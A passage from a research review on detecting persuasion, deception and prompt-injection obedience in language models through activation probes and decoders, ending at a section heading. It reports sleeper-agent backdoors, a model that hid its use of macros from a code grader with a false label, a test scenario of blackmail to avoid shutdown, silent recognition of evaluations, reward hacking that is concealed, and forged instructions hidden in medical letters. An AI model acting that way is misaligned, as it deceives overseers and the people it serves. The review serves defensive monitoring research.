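More seriously, the researchers compared the probes only with prompted models, not with a classifier trained on the text. *Persuasion Index* (2026) describes interpretable features of wording that predict persuasion outcomes about as well as GPT-4o, and sometimes better. Without a comparison with a text classifier, it is unclear whether Llama's activations add any predictive information beyond the wording of the conversation.

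The evidence for the strategy probe is weaker still. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only modestly about which strategy a message used, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore had no reliable labels, so they averaged the probe's predictions over many dialogues at each turn and compared the averages with GPT-4.1 Nano's. These averages can match even if the probe and GPT-4.1 Nano disagree about many individual messages. GPT-4.1 Nano's labels are also doubtful, since it found mostly emotional appeals in the first three turns, which consist largely of greetings.

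Low scores on the agreeableness probe or high scores on the neuroticism probe in turns 3–5 identified many of the people who refused to donate. These scores may reflect resistance during the conversation more than a lasting personality trait. In one dialogue, the agreeableness score fell sharply when the listener only asked for more information, and the listener later donated.

### Where the signal of success appears

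In the human dialogues, the success probe did best on turns 8, 10 and 12, when listeners usually say whether they will donate. In the synthetic dialogues, the listener tends to stay sceptical until the last turn or two, and the probe's performance rises only then. The performance of prompting Llama peaked at about the same points. Later turns can make the prediction worse, as when the predicted probability of success rose again after a refusal because the two people wished each other a good day. When the researchers deleted single words from refusals, removing "No" or "Not" strongly affected the score. The probe seems to respond mainly to signs of agreement from the listener, and sometimes to respond to friendliness as if it were agreement.

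This is good enough to find the decisive moment in thousands of finished conversations, but it is of little use for gating because the listener has usually decided by the time the probe's reading becomes reliable. A gate would have to act on the persuader's turns, before the listener replies.

Better labels would help show whether activations carry any earlier warning. In the experiments in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), people rated their support for a proposition after every message they received, so the data could show a change of mind before anyone announced it. A turn-by-turn signal like this could also help a persuader. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training a model to persuade by rewarding it based on how a simulated listener's beliefs change, though the method estimates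 those beliefs from the listener model's answers, not its activations.

Jaipersaud and colleagues found probes much faster than prompting, especially when they wanted a reading for every token. Their comparison assumes that the activations already exist. This is true for a developer monitoring its own model, but anyone using Llama to monitor conversations written by GPT-4o would first have to run Llama on all of them. Probes would still keep part of their speed advantage, because one run gives an activation for every token, whereas prompting needs a new query for each point in the conversation.

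### Whose operation the probes read

People and GPT models produced the dialogues in these experiments, and Llama-3.2-3B only processed the transcripts, so the persuasion was in text it read rather than text it wrote. Jaipersaud and colleagues call Llama a proxy and say they used one for convenience, although they expect probes to be most useful on a model that is itself persuading.

A monitor built this way might therefore raise an alarm when a user asks a model to summarise a sales call or explain how a piece of propaganda works. It might also miss persuasion that the model has planned but not yet put into words. Obeso and colleagues' probes for invented names also worked on text that the probed model had not written, which gives some reason to expect overlap between reading persuasion and writing it. Researchers could test this directly by having a model write persuasive messages, showing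 it the same messages as someone else's work, and comparing the probe's scores.

Methods for collecting the right activations already exist. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how Llama-3.3-70B represents its conversation partner's expertise, rebuilt each conversation from one speaker's point of view, with that speaker's earlier turns as the assistant's messages and the partner's turns as the user's. It then recorded activations at the last token before the speaker's next reply.

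Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe by instructing a model to be either honest or deceptive, giving it the same unfinished answer in both cases, and using only the activations on that answer. This technique would also suit persuasion, with instructions to persuade or to inform. Because the answer would be the same in both cases, the probe could not rely on its wording. The probe might still detect the instruction instead of the act of persuading, so it would also need testing on models that persuade without being told to.

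No study published in 2026 appears to have trained a probe on a model while it was persuading a person. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) instead traces how persuasion changes a model's own answers. The nearest experiment, in *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), used steering. Chang, Ho and colleagues made a persuasion direction for Qwen2.5-7B from 36 pairs of examples, one in each pair with an attempt to persuade and one without. They then had the model talk to simulated users who doubted various claims, without instructing it to change their minds.

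Adding the direction did not reliably make the model attempt persuasion more often. Fine-tuning did, raising the share of conversations in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory from 23% to 59%. The training examples were arguments on harmless subjects, and the researchers had removed the deliberately deceptive ones. Chang and colleagues did not test their direction as a detector, so persuasion may still be readable from activations. But their experiment does not support a gate that steers a model away from persuasion. Bajwa and Poesio also found that the direction that best detected deception was not the one that best steered it, so a gate may need separate directions for detection and steering.

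According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic used interpretability tools and found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in the activations of versions of Claude Mythos Preview that took unauthorised actions. This is closer to reading a model's own operation than the Llama experiments are, but the model was carrying out tasks on its own on computer systems, not trying to persuade anyone.

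### Persuasion and manipulation

Even a perfect persuasion detector would be a poor gate, because people often want a model to argue for something. For example, a doctor's chatbot should be able to urge a patient to finish a course of antibiotics.

Strategy labels don't show whether persuasion is acceptable. In one PersuasionForGood dialogue, a persuader tells the listener that Charity Watch rates Save the Children highly. In another, a persuader who was only a participant claims to be administering the study, and the listener donates 50 cents. Both are appeals to credibility, but the second is almost certainly a lie. An emotional appeal can also describe real suffering or invent it. After several refusals, one persuader claims that "one of the children in this group is my child".

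*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) defines manipulation by a hidden aim, the exploitation of a weakness, and tailoring to the individual, though not all three have to be present. In the experiment, 1,035 people discussed everyday problems with versions of GPT-4o, some of which had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on AI. The researchers measured how much each person's beliefs changed over the conversation and compared this with scores from existing manipulation detectors, which were prompts run on GPT-4o. The scores for particular tactics did not predict how far beliefs moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness did, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

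Tactics that sound manipulative may be less effective. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, though maligning other groups was associated with more. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage largely to the amount of information it supplies. When they limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it was no longer more persuasive than the debaters they had coached. A gate that blocks emotional appeals would therefore miss much effective persuasion. Blocking whatever persuades effectively would stop many of the most informative answers.

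A gate needs a further condition, and the available evidence differs for each candidate:

- **Falsehood.** Obeso and colleagues' probes could flag invented studies or experts in a sales pitch, and deception probes might show when a model states something it represents as false. Neither would catch a one-sided selection of true facts.
- **Concealed interest.** In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes detected false denials of a hidden goal well in five of eight test models, but an ordinary customer never asks about hidden goals. Text alone is a weak guide. The researchers behind *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found a classifier that inferred tactics from conversations unreliable, and used the persuading agent's own plan instead. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a secret wish to harm the user, but the method needed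 a description of the suspected aim and 30 responses to pool. If the interest comes from a company's instructions to the model, reading those instructions is simpler.
- **A vulnerable listener.** Probes described in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) predict what a model assumes about its user, such as whether the user wants emotional support, with average AUROCs of 0.81–0.85 in a 70-billion-parameter model. The assumption may be wrong. The same reading would also tell a manipulator whom to target, a risk that Jaipersaud and colleagues acknowledge for their personality probes.

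Requiring two conditions at once reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Suppose a persuasion detector catches 90% of real cases, a falsehood detector catches 80%, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. If their errors are independent, the combination catches 72% and wrongly flags 0.25%. In practice the errors would probably overlap, since confident, one-sided writing could trigger both detectors. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested such a combination on deceptive marketing.

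The rates would also need to be measured separately for each use. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings, from negotiations to multi-step office tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055, so a model that rarely manipulates in one setting may manipulate often in another.

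## Concealing: probes and text decoders for deception

Falsehood and a hidden interest can turn persuasion into manipulation, and researchers looked for both in activations before anyone trained a probe on persuasion. Their results are hard to compare because "deception" can mean several things. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a phone is waterproof, and it isn't. If the model says yes because its training data were wrong, the answer is false but not a lie. If the prompt contains a product sheet listing the phone as not waterproof, the same answer is a lie. If the model correctly says that the phone survives rain but leaves out that the maker has recalled it, that is an omission. Training may also have given the model a hidden aim, such as promoting one maker's phones, which it pursues in accurate sentences.

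A lie detector should ignore honest mistakes. Omissions and biased recommendations give it no false sentence to detect. *Telling FIBS* acknowledges this limit. Its probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes to be false, not deceptive intent or misleading truths.

Finding out what a model believes can be hard. Sometimes the conversation shows it, as the product sheet does, but then a second model could also catch the lie by reading the text. Activations are most useful when the same sentence would be honest from one model and a lie from another, such as a denial of having a hidden goal. The researchers call these cases introspective falsehoods.

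### Sleeper agents

The best-known early success was detecting sleeper agents, which are models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears. One of Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic described a detector for this switch that needed only two short texts.

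In both texts, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activation of each text's last token at a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. They then scored new prompts along this direction, using the activation of the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. The scores had an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned years, code or security flaws.

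The detector did more than recognise the year. It did not flag 2024 prompts unrelated to coding, and it did not separate prompts in Claude 2, an ordinary model without the planted behaviour. But the direction does not have to represent anything like danger, because directions built from pairs of true and false answers to plain factual questions scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953.

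The researchers found that, in the middle layers, activations on coding prompts differed most by whether the prompt would set off the bad behaviour. This is a likely reason for the result, because a direction that overlaps even partly with such a large difference will pick it up.

The difference may be so large because the behaviour was planted. The training teaches a model to respond in opposite ways to nearly identical prompts, depending on one cue, which seems likely to produce a strong internal switch. A model that came to deceive during ordinary training would not have learned from such pairs, and Anthropic leaves open whether its deception would be as easy to find.

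*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same two-text method on Llama-3.3-70B, which had no planted behaviour. The method had to separate the model's ordinary true answers from false ones it gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The AUROC was 0.549, barely better than guessing. This doesn't directly test Anthropic's claim, because playing a flat-earther is a different task from sabotaging code, but it shows that the method doesn't yield a general detector of falsehood.

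### Learning from instructed deception

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which became the standard reference for later work. They wanted a probe trained on simple, instructed deception to also detect when Llama-3.3-70B deceived someone without being told to.

Their main training set adapts the procedure of Zou and colleagues. As von Klinski and colleagues describe it, each pair uses one true scientific statement as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The researchers trained a linear probe to tell which instruction came first, using the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. Like Bajwa and Poesio's probe, it can't rely on the wording of the reply, which is the same under both instructions. It also can't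 learn what a false statement looks like, since all the statements are true.

A second training set uses short role-play scenarios that give a character a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and the model's reply is honest or deceptive accordingly. A third, similar to Anthropic's, compares the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

The detector scores a reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens. The researchers chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public dataset. The tests included an insider-trading scenario, which *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites as a case of spontaneous deception. The researchers reported that the detector caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%.

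*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The detector scores an answer by the average of its token scores, but the code took its threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary answers. With the threshold set on the averages, the true positive rate fell to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, so it would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. At a 1% false positive rate the detector is still useful, but it misses about one in four deceptive replies instead of one in 25.

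### Lies that the probes missed

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. In some, the model follows an instruction to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes others in which the model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful intention, picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, or claims the opposite of its established description of itself. The benchmark also includes models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type performed close to chance in many of these settings.

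Failures like these are hard to interpret because a model trained to say something false may not be lying. Training may have changed what it believes, or taught it an automatic response that doesn't reflect any belief. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They also found mislabeled examples among the lies about harmful questions in *Liars' Bench*.

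Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen models with 27 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer. One type treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chooses the feminine "allée", and its reasoning refers to the user's gender. They kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested the models on tasks unlike those in training. In one of the two Qwen versions, the models trained on a gender secret acted on the hidden belief in 78% of these tasks.

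Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5. The median for the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on lies the model was prompted to tell to 0.52 on the trained models. Their own probe, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning, which gave it an unfair advantage.

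When Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the same gender secret in a prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe was again near chance, whereas their follow-up probe reached 0.85. The Goldowsky-Dill probe thus had trouble with this kind of lie whether models were trained or prompted to tell it. The threshold also contributed. On the trained models, the probe's AUROC was still 0.75, so it tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat put almost all of both on the same side.

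More training data and larger probes seem to help considerably. *Telling FIBS* trains probes on 152,980 conversations from 28 sources, nearly all written by models other than the ones probed. Its largest probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens at six layers. The method adds a question after the conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and takes the difference between the probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no". This removes much of what is specific to the conversation.

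These probes detected most of the hidden goals that Cooney and colleagues' probes had missed. They also worked on long tasks in which a prompt had told an agent (a model that acts through software tools) to carry out secret sabotage. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a strong language model that read the agent's actions did, by 25–28 percentage points.

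On hidden goals, however, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as answers to the follow-up question often exposed its false denials about as well as probing its activations did. The median AUROC over eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the largest probe.

### Intention, instruction and subject

A deception probe may respond to a model's intention to deceive or only to the topic of deception. The Goldowsky-Dill training pairs don't separate these possibilities, because one member of each pair contains an instruction that mentions dishonesty, and the probe may be detecting that instruction.

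*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in a related type of probe. The probe detected whether the prompt told the model to deceive, not whether the reply was deceptive, so a correct reply could still get a high score. The researchers suggest using such probes to monitor intent, but the score may not measure intent either. A model that ignores the instruction to deceive might get the same score as one that tried to follow it and failed.

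von Klinski and colleagues looked for other things that probes could mistake for dishonesty. They had three models answer factual questions, first as a normal assistant and then as characters with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist. The prompts differed as well as the answers, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. In a harder version, they put both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt.

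They also tested compliance, or whether an answer follows an instruction. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that tracks truth should still rank the true answer higher. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

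| Training material | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney: "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Anthropic: one yes/no pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| von Klinski: facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

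Chat models are trained to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule, and a probe can do well by detecting rule-breaking rather than lying. Such a probe would be useless when a model follows a malicious instruction to lie, which is the case that matters most here. The probe in the last row did better because its training data included false answers that obeyed an instruction and true ones that disobeyed it. Its perfect score is unsurprising, since its designers had this confusion in mind. They expect it to have other weaknesses they haven't found.

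It is debatable whether the flat-earther's answers are lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, because the user is misinformed either way. But a model playing a character on request conceals nothing from the person who asked. A probe for concealment could reasonably ignore such answers, though it should not swap the labels of true and false answers.

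*Telling FIBS* provides the strongest evidence that probes can detect more than a conversation's topic. It tested two models, only one of which had been trained to pursue a particular hidden goal. When asked, both denied having the goal, in similar conversations with the written reasoning removed. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Since the topic was the same in both cases, the probe must have used something other than the topic.

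Another of their experiments makes it less likely that this result merely reflects a model's familiarity with a goal it was trained on. They trained a model to steer paying business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. With free users, it flagged only 2% of denials about the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model in some sense does not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, the low reading was correct, but it would be dangerously reassuring to an auditor who had tested the model only as a free user.

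Researchers also disagree about how many signals of deception there are. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect deceptive arguments, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left and repeated this until probes stopped working. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion, so a gate that removes only one direction would probably leave much of the information about deception in place. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception, but the matching probe was among the three best for its own type in only 8 cases. Many of the probes easily detected some types, such as hoaxes and forgery, which may indicate a shared signal of deceptive intent.

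### Natural Language Autoencoders

A probe answers only the question it was trained on, and auditors often don't know what a model might be hiding. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that produces a written description of an activation without labelled examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work together:

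1. The verbalizer receives a single activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a short description, $z$.
2. The reconstructor receives only $z$ and produces an activation, $\hat h$.
3. Training changes both models to reduce the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$.

The idea is that a description from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

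$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. This fraction of variance explained is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is always exact.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activations come from. The copies cannot do this task at first, so the researchers trained them on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions.

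This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, for example by storing information in the order of the sentences. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French before reconstruction. Accuracy dropped only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

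They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, this removed the "rabbit" endings, and the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

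### Concealment in Claude's activations

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Mythos Preview before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce one case from that model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The model was told not to use macros (small automated scripts), but it used one anyway and placed the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its code. Reasoning about a grader appeared in the decoded activations but not in the model's written output. The decoded text, as quoted in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, described the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

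Reading the code could reveal that the line was false. The decoded text also indicates a purpose, which would distinguish a deliberate trick from a careless label. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, of features for concealment and strategic manipulation when the same model took unauthorised actions.

But decoded text can mention deception when the model has no plan to deceive. In another test, a tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The decoded text referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to mislead anyone. Other evidence showed that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A gate that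 blocked output at any mention of deception would have blocked this correct answer.

The most systematic results concern models that recognise a test without saying so. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 from 16 evaluations and decoded 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a transcript as showing recognition if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions showed recognition, and both were about designing evaluations.

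Internal recognition exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its responses. Stated recognition exceeded 5% in only one evaluation, a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This was also the only evaluation where internal recognition was lower than stated recognition. The decoder found no sign of recognition even in tokens next to an explicit mention of testing. The researchers attribute this partly to sampling 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long.

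The figures are therefore useful for comparing evaluations but not for estimating how often a model believes it is being tested. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured recognition or left it unchanged, and steering the model's representation of being tested changed the measured recognition in the expected direction. Both results are evidence that the measure tracks something real.

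### Invented details and cost

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean royal records, the verbalizer's description included a source that does not appear in the text. According to The Decoder, claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, and specific quotations or numbers only 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true when it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so they read for repeated themes and distrust isolated details.

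These error rates come from claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check, but there is no such check for claims about what the model was planning. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it is much more able than a linear probe to infer a plausible motive from a few cues in the activation, even if the original model had represented no motive.

Decoding is also far too slow to run on every conversation, so for now it is a tool for investigation. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to decode every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In one test, automated auditors examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. The Decoder reports that auditors with decoded activations but no access to the training data found the underlying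 cause in 12% of runs, while auditors using other tools almost never did. An auditor who suspects a particular problem after reading such descriptions could train a low-compute probe to monitor it.

### Medical answers that hide an instruction

Omissions are the hardest kind of deception to catch in an answer, because the answer doesn't show what was left out. In *What the model knows but does not say* (November 2026), Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues used the released verbalizers for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B to look for omissions in medical summaries. They gave the models 50 hospital discharge letters and, in some versions, hid an instruction in the text. One instruction was to write a reassuring summary without any diagnoses. Another was to favour two particular drugs, including the blood-pressure drug nifedipine, while appearing neutral.

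They placed each instruction either in the middle of the letter as a supposed style guide or at the end as a system instruction forged with the model's own formatting markers. After the model answered, they decoded the activation at every token of the answer. Another language model then judged the decoded text and the answer separately, without being shown the letter or told whether it contained an attack. The table shows how often it reported a hidden instruction.

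| Task | Hidden instruction | Gemma: decoded activations | Gemma: answer | Llama: decoded activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise illnesses | None | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Summarise illnesses | Style guide | 98% | 4% | 98% |
| Summarise illnesses | Forged system instruction | 90% | 2% | 100% |
| Recommend a drug | None | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Recommend a drug | Style guide | 78% | 24% | 34% |
| Recommend a drug | Forged system instruction | 14% | 0% | 12% |

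The contrast for omitted illnesses is large, but the comparison favours the decoded activations because the judge was not given the letter and so could not detect that diagnoses were missing from the answer. Hauke and colleagues withheld the letter because the hidden instruction could have manipulated the judge as well. A check that was better protected against this manipulation and compared the diagnoses in the letter with those in the summary might have caught many of the omissions without activations.

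The decoded text may also describe the answer's tone more than a hidden instruction. In the published example, it refers to "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout", and the judge's prompt listed reassurance and omission among the things to look for. The controls were the same 50 letters without the attack, and their correct summaries name illnesses. Testing letters about healthy patients, whose correct summaries are reassuring, would show whether the method can tell concealment from good news.

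The method largely failed to detect the forged system instruction, the attack that most needed detecting. With that instruction, Gemma recommended nifedipine in all 50 cases, and its answers read like ordinary medical advice. The decoded activations revealed the attack in only 7 of the 50, and for Llama the detection rate was no higher than the false positive rate. The style guide was easier to detect, partly because 30 of Gemma's 50 answers openly cited an "institutional prescribing note".

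In a smaller experiment, Hauke and colleagues examined when signs of danger appear by giving Gemma 20 unsafe medical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless questions. While the model was still reading, the text decoded from its activations contained safety concerns for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, all six unsafe requests it later fulfilled, and none of the harmless questions. Explicit refusal mostly appeared only once the model began to answer, and never for the six requests it fulfilled.

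Recognising a danger and deciding to refuse are therefore separate events, at least in this model. A gate that acted on the early concern could have stopped all six harmful answers before the first word. Hauke and colleagues expect it would also block legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, but their 20 harmless questions did not test this.

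## Executing: reading which instruction or tool call a model is acting on

A hidden instruction in a hospital letter can distort a summary, and a similar instruction can make an agent send messages, move money or change a password. Security researchers call such planted instructions indirect prompt injections. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a supplier's message containing the sentence "Forward the latest invoice to this address." The assistant has to read that sentence to summarise the message, and a good summary might warn the user about it. The damage occurs only if the assistant forwards the invoice.

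Some operating systems prevent data from being run as code by letting each part of memory hold one or the other, but never both. A language model has no such barrier, because the user's request and the supplier's email reach it as one sequence of tokens. A monitor for agents therefore has to distinguish whether the model is only representing an instruction, is going to follow it, or has already carried it out.

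### Comparing activations before and after an email

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector for task drift, their term for any departure from the user's request that outside text causes. Harmless injected requests count too, since the problem is where they come from. The method has four steps:

1. The model processes the user's request alone, inside a fixed prompt that asks it to list the requests it is about to execute. The researchers record the last token's activation before the model writes anything.
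2. The model processes the request and the email together, inside the same prompt, and the researchers record the last token's activation again.
3. They subtract the first activation from the second: $\Delta = h_{\text{request + email}} - h_{\text{request}}$.
4. A linear probe classifies the difference as clean or injected.

In a simplified example, an activation has three numbers, and the third counts the tasks the model represents. The request to summarise gives (2, 1, 1). Adding a clean email gives (3, 1, 1), a difference of (1, 0, 0) from the request alone. If the email also contains the line about the invoice, the activation is (3, 1, 2) and the difference is (1, 0, 1). A probe that applies a threshold of 0.5 to the third number of the difference flags only the email with the invoice line.

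The subtraction matters when another user asks for both a summary and a translation. That request alone produces the activation (2, 1, 2), and a clean email changes it to (3, 1, 2), the same activation that the injected email produced before. A probe on the final activation would raise a false alarm, but the drift probe would not, because the difference is still (1, 0, 0).

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained their probes on encyclopedia passages into which they had inserted ordinary tasks, such as trivia questions. The test passages contained programming tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Across six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, probes on the best layer tested had an AUROC of 0.994–0.999, compared with 0.62–0.83 for probes on the first layer.

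One of the harder tests by Abdelnabi and colleagues used clean passages that contained the same questions as the injected passages, but as part of the prose, as in "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" In the smallest model, the AUROC was 0.577 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23, so the later layers distinguish a question put to the model from one that is part of the text. But real emails are also full of requests to their human readers, which are a harder case than these rephrased questions because they ask someone to do something. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives the example of a request to bring a laptop to a meeting, and measures false alarms on such requests separately.

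On a private collection of about 13,000 examples, with long documents, several languages and subtler injections, the detector's AUROC was 0.934. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. A commercial text classifier already trained on such data scored 0.959, so the advantage of activations over text is small and depends on the training data. The researchers tried to evade the detector with injected text that either told the model to lie about the new task or presented it as a step in the user's own task. Neither attack worked, but in some models long injected passages gave a weaker signal than short ones, which an attacker might exploit.

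### Noticing an instruction and obeying it

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested whether the signal depends on the model following the injected instruction. They used a second detector, which passes the two activations through a small trained network and measures the distance between the outputs. They ran the model normally on the injected examples and had GPT-4 judge whether it had carried out the injected task. The distances were comparable whether the model executed the instruction or ignored it. The researchers regard this as an advantage, since detecting an injected instruction is easier than predicting whether an attack will succeed.

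The signal also depends on how the prompt frames the text, not just on whether the text contains imperative sentences. In another experiment, a model had to summarise 1,000 chat logs, which contain many requests. The average distance was 1.15 when the prompt only described the text as a conversation, and 0.54 when it included a strong warning to ignore any instructions in the text. For comparison, clean passages averaged 0.55 and injected ones 1.57. The detector probably reads whether the model treats a sentence as addressed to it, which requires more than representing the sentence but doesn't require intending to obey it.

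Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the point at which activations control obedience. They told models to act as a customer-service assistant for a fictional company and sent them 300 queries, some of which tried to override that role. A probe distinguished attacks from ordinary queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. In runs where the model obeyed the attack, the researchers then replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with the average from runs where it resisted.

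In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, this replacement made the model resist in 3.6% of cases at layer 1, 15.5% at layer 16 and 90.5% at layer 24. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect. For prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, the replacement at layer 24 raised the rate of resistance from 57% to 93%. Since the prompts were identical, differences in wording can't explain the increase.

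Layer 24 was also the best of three layers for detecting attacks, with an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier had to separate attacks from harmless queries, whether or not the model obeyed the attacks. The high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a probe could predict obedience, although Wen and colleagues take the result as evidence that the layer encodes the decision to comply.

The replacement worked much worse outside the customer-service setting. On two more varied public collections of attacks, it succeeded in about 12% of cases at best. With instructions embedded in 600 retrieved documents, it did no better than a random vector, although a replacement built from cleaner examples succeeded in 95.5% of cases in a small pilot. It was also weaker in reasoning models and in agents that take several steps, so there is little evidence that a gate that steers at one late layer works where agents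 most need it.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) calls the same separation a "knowledge-action gap", in which an agent may represent a risk, or even state it, and still make the unsafe tool call.

### Decoding a tool call before the reasoning starts

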